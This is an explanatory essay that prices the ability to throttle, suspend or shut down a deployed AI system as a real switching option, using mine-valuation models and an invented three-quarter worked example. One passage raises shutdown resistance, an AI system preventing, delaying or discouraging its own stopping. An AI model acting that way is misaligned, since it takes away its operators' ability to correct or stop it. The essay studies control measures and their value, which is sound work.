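# Pricing the ability to throttle or shut down a deployed AI system as a switching option

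## What a switching option is and what can be switched in an AI deployment

A switching option is the right to turn an operation off when conditions worsen and on again when they improve. For example, the owner of a gold mine can close it when the gold price falls and reopen it when the price recovers. Switching options are a type of real option, which is a right, but not an obligation, to change a project later by delaying, expanding, suspending or abandoning it. Since about 1980, economists have developed ways to price these rights for mines, oil fields and factories. A company that serves an AI system from its own computers has a power that looks similar, since it can cut the service back, suspend it or end it permanently. There is no market for that power and no standard way to price it, but its value still matters because companies have to decide how much to spend on keeping it and some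 legislators want to make it compulsory.

### A right without an obligation

Suppose a company has a year to decide whether to pay a cost I for something worth V. It will pay if V turns out higher than I and decline if V turns out lower, so its payoff is max(V − I, 0), the larger of V − I and zero. A company that had promised to pay would get V − I even if that were negative.

Because the payoff cannot fall below zero, the holder of an option gains from uncertainty. In an invented example that ignores interest, a project costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 110 or 90, with equal probability. A company committed to investing makes 10 or loses 10, an average of zero. A company that can wait and see makes 10 or nothing, an average of 5. If the project could instead be worth 150 or 50, the committed company would still average zero, but the one that can wait would average 25. Copeland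 and Keenan (1998), writing for managers in *The McKinsey Quarterly*, say flexibility is worth "a lot, if uncertainty is high". But the holder gains only if it learns the outcome while it can still choose whether to invest. Delay alone is not enough. In *Real Options*, Trigeorgis gives the example of a firm that environmental rules require to invest some years from now, so it cannot choose whether to invest when the time comes.

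Companies usually judge an investment by its net present value. They forecast the cash it will bring in, discount each year's sum for delay and risk, subtract the cost, and go ahead if the result is positive. The forecast assumes one fixed plan, such as building at once and running at full scale until the plant wears out. Trigeorgis objects that managers revise their plans as news arrives, and he uses an oil project to show how large the error can be. The project costs $104 million. In a year it will be worth $180 million if the oil price rises and $60 million if it falls, with even odds. Discounted at 20 percent, its expected value is $100 million today, so the net present value is minus $4 million and, by this rule, the company should reject the project.

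But suppose the company holds a lease that lets it wait a year. By then the cost has grown with interest to $112.32 million. If oil has risen, the company invests and gains 180 − 112.32 = $67.68 million. If oil has fallen, it doesn't invest and gains nothing. Trigeorgis gives the good case a weight of 0.4, rather than 0.5, to correct for risk. He derives this weight from the market price of oil, which moves in step with the project. Discounted at the risk-free rate of 8 percent, the opportunity is worth $25.07 million. The right to wait is therefore worth $29.07 million, the difference between −4 and 25.07. Trigeorgis keeps net present value as the first term of a sum and adds the value of the options to it.

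Waiting is one of several options a manager can have. The owner of an empty plot has an option to wait until rents justify building. A manufacturer that builds a larger plant than its current orders require has an option to expand. *Identifying Real Options* (Harvey, 1999) uses farming to illustrate the option to suspend and restart. If fertilizer, water and harvesting would cost more than the crop will sell for, the farmer can leave the field idle that year and plant it again later. The paper's example of an option to abandon is a clothing company that spends a year developing a new line and drops it if fashion has shifted away from it.

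The payoff has the same form in all these cases. A firm that can abandon a project compares its remaining value, V, with the assets' value in another use, A, and gains max(A − V, 0). A firm that can suspend operations chooses again each period and runs only when revenue covers the running costs. In Trigeorgis's oil project, the right to enlarge the plant by half for another $40 million adds $18.5 million to the project's value, and the right to move the assets to another use adds $6.67 million.

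Harvey uses "switching option" for the most general case, an operation that its owner can turn off and on repeatedly. Turning it off resembles a put, the right to sell something at a set price, and turning it on again resembles a call, the right to buy. The set price corresponds to the cost of switching. For a mine, closing means paying severance and guarding the machinery, and reopening means paying for hiring and refurbishment. GlobalCapital's *Real Options*, a primer by the risk consultant Christopher Culp, instead uses the term for the ability to change inputs or outputs, as when an electricity company moves from gas to coal. Harvey's sense fits a deployed AI system better.

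For the operator of such a system, V becomes the losses it would avoid by stopping, and I becomes the income it would give up plus the switching cost. The switching cost is the one-time cost of changing mode, including the cost of customers who leave and services that break. Exercising the option, the finance term for using it, means throttling, suspending or shutting down the system. The operator gains from doing so when V exceeds I.

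### Four operating modes

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, its weights, which the company loads onto chips in a data center. Customers send requests to those chips and get answers back, but the file stays where it is. Every request passes through machines that the company or its partners control, so the company can change what happens to it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, catalogues the changes a developer can make. These fit into four operating modes: full service, throttled, suspended and permanently shut down.

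Full service means that every paying customer gets answers up to the limits in the contract, though the system may still refuse some requests. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it also ran classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. The operator therefore chooses what counts as full service, and that baseline already includes some caution.

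Throttling limits a system's capacity, users or permitted uses without shutting it down. The operator can cap the number of users, prompts per hour or applications built on the model. It can block particular customers or everyone not on an approved list. It can also leave access unchanged and limit what the model does by shortening the amount of text it can work with at once, filtering its outputs, stopping it from browsing the web or using other software, or forbidding high-stakes applications in the terms of use.

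How quickly a restriction takes effect depends on the measure. Capping prompts only requires changing a setting, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that software should trigger some restrictions automatically when a failure would unfold faster than people could deliberate. Removing a dangerous skill takes further training, and they caution that one common method only steers the model away from dangerous outputs and leaves the skill in place. Anthropic spent part of June 2026 training a new classifier to block one reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. The classifier stops that technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often than the old one did. Throttling typically causes modest losses like these for many users who have done nothing wrong. An approved list can protect the users who depend on the system most. In one of O'Brien and colleagues'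 scenarios, a company caps everyone's prompts except those of customers such as emergency services and energy firms, and lifts the cap some months later.

Suspension is a stop that the operator can reverse. The servers reject requests, and the weights stay in storage. In the stronger version, the operator cuts the power to the part of the data center that hosts the model. In a recent case, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on Friday, June 12, 2026, three days after their release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had disabled both models for all users by late that evening, within hours of the order.

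The restart was slower and happened in stages. Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on June 26. The government lifted the controls by June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, nineteen days after the stop. It returned first on Anthropic's own platforms, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow.

The cost of the suspension is harder to estimate, but it was probably lower than the cost of a similar stop later in a model's life. Anthropic's older models kept running, so customers could fall back on them, and few businesses can have rebuilt much around a model in three days. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about two earlier withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after sixteen hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on either. Once other companies have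 built on a model, stopping it can break their products and send them to a competitor, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. The switching cost therefore tends to rise the longer the system runs and the more people rely on it.

Permanent shutdown is abandonment, a stop with no right to restart. The closest commercial equivalent is retirement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes how a model moves from active to legacy to deprecated to retired, at which point requests to it fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for public models, though dates may differ on cloud platforms. Companies usually retire models because of the expense of keeping them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available, and lists the drawbacks of retirement, including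 the loss to users who valued the model and the harm to research. The company can give the retired model's computing capacity to another model, much as a mine's owner can recover its scrap value.

Retirement need not be permanent. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it can bring one back. In option terms, such a model is closer to a long suspension, whatever its customers have lost. Only destroying the weights, which O'Brien and colleagues list under decommissioning, rules out a restart. An operator that keeps the weights gives up little and retains a right that might later be worth something, unless keeping them is itself dangerous, for example because someone might steal them.

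An operator can use these modes only if it has prepared for them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a dedicated team, written response plans, fallback systems for customers, and contracts that allow the developer to restrict service. The company pays these standing costs whether or not it ever uses the switch.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can copy the file and run the model on their own machines without sending requests through the developer's computers. The developer can take down its own copy and stop offering the download, but this doesn't affect copies that others already have. OpenAI warns in the model card for gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models, that attackers could retrain the models for harm and that OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from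 their framework because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" there. A leak or theft of the weights has the same effect without the developer's consent.

Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, and the developer gives up its switching option by doing it. Like the bound company, it then receives V − I even when that is negative. The old objection to net present value is much weaker here, because the developer has committed to one plan. Before publishing, it still has the option to wait, which may be worth a good deal because it is the last option the developer has over that model.

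Someone other than the developer could in principle hold the switch. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed a chip that would run only with valid authorization, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Whoever issued the authorizations could then cut off a downloaded model's computing power, if the model ran on such chips.

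### Ability, authority and decision

The same Axios article shows how loosely people use the phrase "kill switch". MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells Agent Kill Switch for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. It blocks the credentials an agent needs, and can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company's account. This is very different from a chip that needs a license to run. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear who would activate them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

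When pricing the option, it helps to separate the ability to throttle or shut down the system from the authority to order its use and the decision to use it. Engineers build and maintain the technical ability. The authority may belong to the company, a customer or a government. The decision is an event, and particular people have to make it, probably in a hurry and on poor evidence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill still before Congress, likewise puts the duty to maintain the ability and the government's power to order its use in separate clauses.

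In June 2026 Anthropic had the ability to suspend service, but the government had the authority to order a suspension under export control law, and it made the decision. Anthropic complied, though it thought the decision was mistaken. The order covered only foreign nationals, but the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it could comply only by suspending service for everyone. Had it been able to throttle by nationality, it could have kept serving American customers for those nineteen days. A finer set of modes therefore has a value of its own, even when the company switches under an order it opposes.

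Of the three, only the ability is something a company can build and budget for in advance. Its worth depends on the other two, since a switch is worth less to its owner than max(V − I, 0) if nobody is willing to use it, or if someone else can force the company to use it at a bad moment. Pricing the ability raises two questions. The first is how much it is worth to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down a deployed AI system. The second is how much of that value remains if the system may prevent, delay or discourage its own stopping, behavior known as shutdown resistance. The models built for mines offer a starting point for the first question but don't address the second, because a mine cannot interfere with its own closure.

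## The case for pricing: the model of a mine that can close and reopen

A switch is worth the difference between the value of an operation with it and the value of the same operation without it. To calculate both, an analyst needs to know what the operation earns in each mode, what each change of mode costs, and how conditions are likely to move. Economists have estimated these things for copper mines since the 1980s and have put a dollar figure on the right to close and reopen a mine. An AI service is similar: it earns income while it runs, it costs something to stop and restart, and it faces changing demand and risks. Any budget its operator sets for the switch implies some view of what the switch is worth. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) already applies a real-options model to a related problem, when companies should adopt AI.

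### Switching for free

McDonald and Siegel (1985), in *Investment and the Valuation of Firms*, studied a firm with an option to shut down. In the simplest case, the firm can stop and restart at no cost, so each year it runs only if its revenue, x, is higher than its running cost, c. The year is then worth max(x − c, 0), which is the payoff of a call option on the revenue with the running cost as its exercise price. Because switching is free, this year's choice doesn't affect next year's, so an analyst can value the firm by pricing a separate call option for each year and adding them up.

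Suppose a firm costs 1 a year to run and currently takes in 1 a year. Its revenue has no trend but moves by about 10 percent in a typical year, and the firm discounts future money at 2.5 percent a year. If it had to run forever, it would be worth nothing, because its expected revenue would always equal its cost. If it can stop for free, its expected annual profit is about 0.04 after one year, 0.08 after four years and 0.16 after sixteen. The profit grows because revenue has had longer to move away from 1, and the firm keeps the gains while avoiding the losses. The discounted profits for all future years add up to 8.7, so the right to stop is worth almost nine years of running costs.

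Once switching costs money, the mine's value is no longer simply the sum of the calls. An owner who closes the mine this year will have to pay to reopen it, so the value of next year's call depends on what the owner does now.

### A copper mine that can close, reopen or be abandoned

Brennan and Schwartz's *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments* (1985) solved this harder problem for a hypothetical copper mine. The mine holds 150 million pounds of copper and can produce 10 million pounds a year at a cost of 50 cents a pound. Closing or reopening it costs $200,000 each time. A closed mine costs $500,000 a year to maintain, and the owner can abandon it at any time at no cost. These costs rise with inflation.

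The example became a standard test for new methods. Chen, Tarnopolskaya and colleagues, in *Switching Surfaces for Optimal Natural Resource Extraction under Uncertainty*, recalculated it by simulating a million possible paths of the copper price, and came within $30,000 of each of the original values. The original values, in millions of dollars, are:

| Copper price per pound | Mine now open | Mine now closed | Difference | Best action |
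|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 4.15 | 4.35 | −0.20 | Close |
| $0.50 | 7.95 | 8.11 | −0.16 | Leave as it is |
| $0.60 | 12.52 | 12.49 | 0.03 | Leave as it is |
| $0.70 | 17.56 | 17.38 | 0.18 | Leave as it is |
| $0.80 | 22.88 | 22.68 | 0.20 | Open |
| $1.00 | 34.01 | 33.81 | 0.20 | Open |

When copper sells for 40 cents a pound, the mine is worth $200,000 more closed than open, which equals the cost of closing it, so the owner closes it. At 80 cents it is worth $200,000 more open, and the owner opens it. In between, the difference is less than the cost of switching, so the owner leaves the mine as it is. At 50 cents, for example, an open mine keeps running and an otherwise identical closed one stays shut. This gap between the conditions that justify stopping and those that justify restarting is called hysteresis.

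When copper is cheap, much of the mine's value comes from the owner's rights to close, reopen and abandon it. At 50 cents a pound, the mine would have a negative value if the owner had to keep operating it until the copper ran out. With those rights, it is worth about $8 million. Even at a dollar a pound, twice the production cost, the rights add almost 13 percent to the mine's value.

The calculation that gives the value also gives a rule for using the switch. Cortazar, Gravet and Urzua describe the rule as three critical prices in *The Valuation of Multidimensional American Real Options using Computer-based Simulation*. The owner closes an open mine at one, reopens a closed mine at another, and abandons a closed mine at the third. They count this among the method's advantages over ordinary discounted cash flow, because managers learn in advance which events to watch for and how to respond.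 An AI operator needs the same information to write a response plan.

The critical prices also depend on how much life the mine has left. Chen and colleagues found that, near the end of the mining license, temporary closure isn't worthwhile at any price. The owner should either keep the mine running or abandon it, because too little time is left to recover the cost of reopening. The same reasoning would apply to an AI model that its developer expects to replace in a few months.

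### The two-mode model

Dixit (1988), in *Entry And Exit Decisions Under Uncertainty*, simplified the problem to a firm that has no ore to run out, is either active or idle, and can switch between the two as often as it likes. An idle firm holds a call option on being active, and an active firm holds one on being idle. The version below adds a cost of staying idle, as in the copper mine.

Suppose annual revenue x changes over a short time dt according to

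dx = μx dt + σx dW

Here μ is the trend, σ is the volatility and dW is a random shock that is as likely to be positive as negative. The operation costs c a year while it is on and m a year while it is off. Suspending it costs E and restarting it costs K. The owner discounts at a rate ρ, which must be higher than μ because otherwise the value of future revenue would be infinite.

While the operation is on, its value V must earn the owner a return of ρ. That return is the profit, x − c, plus the expected change in V. The trend contributes μxV′ to the expected change, where V′ is the slope of V. Volatility contributes ½σ²x²V″, where V″ is the curvature, because equal moves up and down don't cancel out when V is curved. Setting the two sides equal gives

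½σ²x²V″ + μxV′ − ρV + x − c = 0

One solution is x/(ρ − μ) − c/ρ, the value of an operation that has to run forever. The equation still holds after adding any multiple of x^β, as long as β satisfies

½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − ρ = 0

This equation has two roots, β₁, which is greater than 1, and β₂, which is negative. The added term is the value of being able to stop. That ability should be worth almost nothing when revenue is very high, so the term must shrink as x grows, which leaves only x^β₂. When the operation is off, the owner loses m a year instead of earning x − c, and the added term is the value of being able to restart. It should be worth almost nothing when revenue is close to zero, which leaves only x^β₁. The two values are therefore

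V_off = A·x^β₁ − m/ρ

V_on = x/(ρ − μ) − c/ρ + B·x^β₂

A and B are positive numbers that depend on the costs and the volatility. B·x^β₂ is the price of the switch for a running operation. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* (Davis and Cairns, 2015) describes this term as an endlessly repeated put, because the right to close includes a right to reopen, which includes a right to close again, and so on.

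To find A and B, the analyst must also find the thresholds. Let H be the revenue at which the owner restarts and L the revenue at which the owner suspends. At H, V_on must exceed V_off by exactly K. If the gap were larger, the owner should have restarted earlier, and if it were smaller, restarting would lose money. At L, for the same reason, V_off must exceed V_on by exactly E.

The slopes of V_on and V_off must also match at both thresholds. If they differed at H, the owner could do better by waiting a moment, then restarting if revenue rose and staying off if it fell, so H would not be the best place to switch. The two conditions at each threshold give four equations for the four unknowns A, B, H and L. There is no general formula for the solution, but a computer can find it almost immediately.

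### Why the owner waits

Let D be V_on − V_off, the advantage of being on. Subtracting the equation for V_off from the one for V_on gives

½σ²x²D″ + μxD′ − ρD + x − (c − m) = 0

At H, D equals K and its slope is zero. D never rises above K, because an owner who could gain more than K by restarting would already have done so. It therefore reaches its peak at H and curves downward there, so D″ is negative. Putting this into the equation gives

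H = c − m + ρK + ½σ²H²|D″|

The last term is positive, so H must be above c − m + ρK. At L, D is at its lowest point, −E, and curves upward, so by the same steps L must be below c − m − ρE.

These limits describe an owner who expects revenue to stay at today's level forever. That owner would restart once x covered the extra cost of running, c − m, plus interest on the restart cost, ρK, and would stop once the annual loss from staying on exceeded the interest on the suspension cost. When revenue is uncertain, the owner should wait longer before restarting or stopping, because revenue might soon reverse and the owner would have to pay to switch back.

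In one of Dixit's numerical cases, the firm described earlier must pay 4 to restart. Its running cost is 1, the volatility is 10 percent and the discount rate is 2.5 percent. Suspending is free, and the firm pays nothing while it is off. An owner who ignored uncertainty would restart at a revenue of 1.10 and stop at 1.00. The best policy is to restart at about 1.47 and stop at about 0.77, so the firm should keep running until it loses about 23 cents per dollar of running costs.

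In this case B is about 7.7, so a running firm with a revenue of 1 is worth 7.7. It would be worth 8.7 if switching were free and zero if it could never stop. The restart cost equals four years of running costs, but it reduces the switch's value by only about 12 percent because the firm can pay it less often by waiting.

In the same equations, doubling the volatility to 20 percent moves the thresholds to about 1.78 and 0.66 and raises the value of the switch from 7.7 to 15.0. The switch is worth more, but the owner waits longer to use it. With volatility back at 10 percent, cutting the restart cost from 4 to 0.4 gives thresholds of about 1.17 and 0.87. The gap between them is still more than two-fifths of the gap at the higher restart cost, which fits Dixit's conclusion that even small sunk costs can cause substantial hysteresis.

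The gap between the two thresholds disappears only when the owner can undo a switch without losing anything. Davis and Cairns consider an owner who recovers the whole investment on closing, so E equals −K. The thresholds then coincide, and uncertainty has no effect on when to switch. Davis and Cairns also find that even slightly irreversible investments have much in common with completely irreversible ones.

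*On the timing of non-renewable resource extraction with regime switching prices* (Insley, 2015) gives a more detailed industrial example. An oil-sands project has fixed costs of $34 million a year when operating and $21.9 million when mothballed, so mothballing it saves only about a third of them. If all the reserves remain and oil is in a low-price period, the operator should mothball the project at $52 a barrel and reactivate it at $54. This gap is much narrower than in Dixit's case. The $5 million switching cost is small for a project of this size, and the oil price tends to return to a long-run level.

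Hysteresis could also explain behavior that looks irrational. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms often stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. They may be avoiding the cost of a restart. But the model doesn't prove that any particular firm is doing this, since a manager who refused to admit failure would also keep a losing business open.

### What the symbols mean for an AI service

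Each symbol has a counterpart in a deployed AI system:

| Symbol | Copper mine | Deployed AI system |
|---|---|---|
| x | Annual revenue from copper | Annual income from the service, minus the losses the operator expects it to cause |
| μ | Trend in the copper price | Expected growth in x, or decline as competitors release better models |
| σ | Volatility of the copper price | How much x moves with demand and with news about the system's risks |
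| c | Labor, fuel and equipment | Computing, electricity, support staff and monitoring |
| m | Maintaining a closed mine | Storing the weights and keeping staff and computing capacity ready while the service is off |
| E | Severance and securing the site | Refunds, contract penalties and moving customers to a fallback |
| K | Hiring and refurbishment | New tests and safeguards, any required approvals and winning back customers |
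| ρ | Return the owner requires | Return the operator requires |

The copper mine's owner can't use the pit for anything else while it is closed, but an AI company can often use a suspended system's chips to serve another model. If the income from this exceeds the other costs of staying off, the net cost m is negative. Both simple limits then rise, because the system now has to earn more than its replacement would. A company with a good fallback model should therefore be quicker to suspend its newest one and slower to bring it back.

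The operator may also pay some standing costs in both modes, such as the salaries of a response team. These lower V_on and V_off equally, so they don't change the thresholds, but they do affect whether the switch is worth building. In Dixit's case the switch is worth 7.7 at a revenue of 1. At a discount rate of 2.5 percent, that would justify a permanent standing cost of up to 0.19 a year, or 19 percent of running costs, if the switch cost nothing to build. An AI company would want this kind of answer, although these figures don't describe a real AI system.

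A more serious difficulty is that revenue, x, can approach zero in the model but never becomes negative, so the operation can't lose more than c in a year. An AI system could cause losses far greater than its running costs. It may be better to treat income as fixed and let expected harm vary. Let y be the annual income after running costs, and h the annual losses that the operator expects from the system. Running the system then earns y − h a year, and h follows the same random process that x did. An operator that expected h to stay constant would stop when it rose above y + m + ρE and restart when it fell below y + m − ρK. Uncertainty about h raises the stopping threshold and lowers the restarting threshold.

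The case for pricing is stronger in this form because the model puts a value on the operator's ability to cut off losses that would otherwise have no upper limit. But it also has the uncomfortable implication that the more uncertain the future harm, the more harm the operator should accept before stopping, because the danger might pass and restarting is expensive. Lower switching costs make earlier stopping worthwhile, and the operator can reduce them by, for example, keeping a fallback ready for customers and agreeing in advance on the tests the system must pass before it returns. The model's h includes only the operator's own losses, so a regulator who included harm to everyone else would want the system stopped sooner.

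A model of throttling needs more than two modes. *Corporate Investment Decisions with Switch Flexibility, Constraints, and Path-dependency* presents a model with four scales of operation, an idle state and abandonment. A table lists the cost of moving from each mode to every other, and at each decision date the firm picks the mode with the highest value after subtracting the cost of the move. For an AI system, the table would show whether going straight from full service to suspension costs more or less than throttling first. The paper recommends considering flexibility and its cost when designing a project. For an AI system, this would include the controls for throttling by customer or by use.

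### What the model assumes

The owner of a mine can look up the copper price at any time. In the model, an AI operator likewise always knows the current value of x or h. Income is easy to measure, but expected harm has no market price. Brennan and Schwartz could also use commodity markets to correct for risk, whereas an AI operator has to estimate the trend and choose a discount rate.

The model also assumes that revenue moves randomly but without jumps, so it always passes through L on its way down and the owner can stop exactly there. If the first sign of trouble is a major accident, the operator takes the loss before it can act. Some models relax this assumption. In Insley's oil example, the market can shift suddenly between periods with different long-run prices, and the best mothballing price is $52 in the low-price period but $37.50 in the high-price one. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse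 Hysteresis'*, adds unpredictable technical progress to a model of research investment and finds that a firm may abandon a project earlier than the ordinary break-even rule suggests. The advice to keep operating through losses therefore depends on the kind of uncertainty.

The mine's owner knows the switching costs in advance, and they change only with inflation, whereas the costs of switching an AI service tend to rise with use. *Corporate Investment Decisions* shows that a model can include costs that vary with how much a firm has used its equipment, but someone still has to estimate how they vary.

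The model also assumes that the owner follows the best policy, switching as soon as revenue reaches a threshold. Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, used records of mine openings and closings to study whether real managers do so.

Finally, in this model, the operation stops immediately and with certainty once the owner decides to stop it and pays E. B·x^β₂ is therefore the price of a perfectly reliable switch.

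## A worked example: what throttling, suspension and permanent shutdown are each worth

Solving the mine model requires a computer because prices move continuously. The same reasoning can be done with only arithmetic if a deployment lasts just three quarters and its risk takes only a few values. The deployment below and all its figures, in millions of dollars, are invented. The period is short enough to ignore discounting.

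The service launches at full scale and brings in 100 a quarter after running costs. The operator expects it to cause 50 of harm in the first quarter. At the start of the second quarter, the operator learns whether the system is in a good or bad state. With probability 0.75 it is good, and expected harm falls to 30 a quarter and stays there. With probability 0.25 it is bad, perhaps because someone has found a way around the safeguards, and expected harm rises to 200 a quarter. Engineers then have an even chance of repairing the system by the third quarter, whether or not it is running, and repair would lower expected harm to 30 a quarter. For now, the operator counts all harm as its own loss, and every switch works when the operator uses it.

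### The deployment without a switch

The first quarter earns 100 − 50 = 50. If the state is good, each of the other two quarters earns 100 − 30 = 70, for a total of 140.

If the state is bad, the second quarter loses 100. The third earns 70 if the repair succeeds and loses another 100 if it fails, for an average of −15. The bad branch is therefore worth −115, and the whole deployment is worth

50 + 0.75 × 140 + 0.25 × (−115) = 126.25

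The company would launch on these numbers, even though it has a one-in-four chance of being stuck with a service whose harm is twice its earnings.

### Suspension and permanent shutdown

Suppose the operator can suspend the service for 20 and restart it for 10. To find out when it should do so, the calculation starts at the end and works back. Kulatilaka (1988), in *Interdependencies Between Operating Options*, used this method for a project with any number of operating modes. In the last period, the firm picks the mode with the highest profit after subtracting the cost of moving to it. In each earlier period, it adds the expected value of starting the next period in that mode. As a formula,

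F(m) = max over i of [profit in mode i − cost of moving from m to i + expected F(i) next period]

where m is the mode the firm is already in and i is the mode it chooses. The expected value also depends on what the firm knows about the state.

In the third quarter of the bad branch, if the service is suspended and the repair has succeeded, restarting earns 70 − 10 = 60. If the repair has failed, the operator leaves the service off and earns nothing. Entering the quarter suspended is therefore worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30 on average. If the service is still running, it earns 70 after a successful repair. After a failed one, the operator pays 20 to suspend it rather than lose 100. Entering the quarter running is therefore worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × (−20) = 25 on average.

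In the second quarter, suspending costs 20 and leads to the 30, for a total of 10. Running loses 100 and leads to the 25, for a total of −75. The operator suspends, and the deployment is worth

50 + 0.75 × 140 + 0.25 × 10 = 157.5

The switch is worth 31.25, the difference between this value and 126.25. All of that comes from the bad branch, because the operator has no reason to stop a service that makes money.

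If the operator can only shut the service down permanently, also at a cost of 20, the bad branch is worth −20, the deployment is worth 150, and the switch is worth 23.75. The right to restart adds 7.5, which is the 30 it adds in the bad branch times the 0.25 chance of reaching that branch. About three-quarters of the value of suspension therefore comes from being able to stop.

An operator that can suspend gains nothing from an additional right to shut down permanently, since it can leave the service off. In Kulatilaka's numerical example with no scrap value, adding abandonment to temporary shutdown had a negligible effect. Permanent shutdown becomes attractive only if it frees resources that suspension ties up, such as chips the operator has to reserve for a restart. In the bad branch, it would have to free resources worth more than 30, the value of the right to restart.

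The operator also stops sooner when it can restart the system later. If we vary the bad-state harm in the same calculation, suspending becomes worthwhile once harm exceeds about 117 a quarter, while permanent shutdown becomes worthwhile only above 145. The gap is much wider for Kulatilaka's project, which breaks even at a price of 0.50 and has ten periods left. A firm that can shut the project down temporarily does so when the price falls below 0.45, but a firm that can only abandon it keeps operating until the price falls below 0.16.

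### Learning about the bad state in time

The operator in this example knows the state as soon as the second quarter begins. If it found out only at the end of that quarter, it would already have lost 100. It could still suspend the system for the third quarter if the repair failed, so the bad branch would be worth −75 and the switch would be worth 10. The one-quarter delay removes 21.25, about two-thirds of the switch's value, which a perfect early warning would restore.

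Real warnings make mistakes. In the bad state, a correct alarm improves the result by 85, from −75 to 10. In the good state, a false alarm costs 100, because the operator pays 20 to suspend, loses a quarter's profit of 70 and pays 10 to restart. An alarm that catches 90 percent of bad states and also sounds in 10 percent of good ones therefore adds

0.25 × 0.9 × 85 − 0.75 × 0.1 × 100 = 11.6

This is a little over half the value of a perfect warning. How often an alarm is right is a poor guide to its value. An alarm that never sounds is right 75 percent of the time and adds nothing. An alarm that sounds in every bad state and a third of good ones is right equally often, but an operator that acted on it would lose 3.75.

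*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) makes this argument about alarms that tell an AI agent to abandon an attempt at a task and start over. When the alarm catches an attempt that was going to fail, the gain is only the chance that the new attempt succeeds, so even an accurate alarm is worth little if starting over rarely helps. Similarly, a warning about a deployed service is worth little if the operator has no good mode to switch to.

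### When throttling beats suspension

Trigeorgis treats cutting back a project as a put option on part of it. If a firm gives up a fraction c of a project worth V and saves an outlay of I, the option pays max(I − cV, 0). For an AI service, I is mostly the harm avoided, and cV is the revenue lost because of the restriction.

Suppose the operator can throttle the service for 5 and lift the throttle at no cost. The throttle caps everyone's use, which cuts quarterly revenue from 100 to 40 and bad-state harm from 200 to 80. The second quarter then yields 40 − 80 − 5 = −45. In the third, the operator lifts the cap and earns 70 if the repair succeeds, or keeps it and loses 40 if the repair fails, for an average of 15. The bad branch is therefore worth −30, much better than full service but worse than suspension. Even if the operator could also suspend later, this plan would be worth only −20, so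 the operator should suspend at once.

A different throttle, which blocks the dangerous uses instead of limiting all uses, might still cut revenue to 40 but reduce harm to 20. The operator would then earn 40 − 20 − 5 = 15 in the second quarter and either 70 or 20 in the third, an average of 45. The bad branch would be worth 15 + 45 = 60, and the operator would throttle instead of suspending.

| Modes available besides full service | Value of bad branch | Value of deployment | Value of the added modes |
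|---|---|---|---|
| None | −115 | 126.25 | 0 |
| General cap only | −30 | 147.5 | 21.25 |
| Permanent shutdown only | −20 | 150 | 23.75 |
| Suspension and restart | 10 | 157.5 | 31.25 |
| Targeted throttle only | 60 | 170 | 43.75 |
| Targeted throttle, suspension, restart and permanent shutdown | 60 | 170 | 43.75 |

Throttling can make this service profitable only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the revenue. The general cap removes 60 percent of both, so the service still does two dollars of harm for each dollar it earns, and a tighter cap would not change that ratio. The targeted throttle removes the same 60 percent of revenue but 90 percent of the harm, which turns the loss into a profit.

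The exact condition also depends on switching costs. If the throttled system causes harm of h per quarter in the bad state, a plan to throttle until the repair succeeds gives the bad branch a value of 90 − 1.5h. The 1.5 is the expected number of quarters in the bad state, since the second quarter is certain to be bad and the third is bad half the time. Throttling is therefore better than running at full service, which is worth −115, when h is below about 137, and better than suspension, which is worth 10, when h is below about 53.

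A throttled service can therefore lose up to about 13 a quarter and still be better than suspension. Suspending and possibly restarting costs 25 on average, compared with 5 for throttling, and the saving of 20 covers small losses for a while. This advantage would shrink if customers left during throttling and the company had to win them back.

The return of Fable 5 in July 2026 involved both kinds of restriction. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, the service sends each blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The customer still gets an answer, so the company probably loses less revenue than it would by refusing. The new classifier also interrupts ordinary programming work, which adds to its cost. The article also reports weekly usage limits through July 7. Whatever their purpose, these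 limits act as a general cap because they restrict harmless and dangerous use alike.

### Why the values do not add up

Suspension is worth 31.25 by itself and the targeted throttle is worth 43.75. Having both is worth 43.75 rather than the sum of 75, because both protect against the same bad state and the operator can use only one at a time. The throttle would therefore add 12.5 for an operator that already had suspension, and suspension would add nothing for one that already had the throttle.

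Options can also raise each other's value. The right to restart adds 7.5 if the operator can stop the system, and nothing otherwise. Trigeorgis's *The Nature of Option Interactions and the Valuation of Investments* (1993) finds that these interactions can be positive or negative, and large or small, depending on the type of options, their order, the time between them and how profitable each would be to use immediately. Adding up the separate values of safety controls could therefore badly overstate or understate what the whole set is worth.

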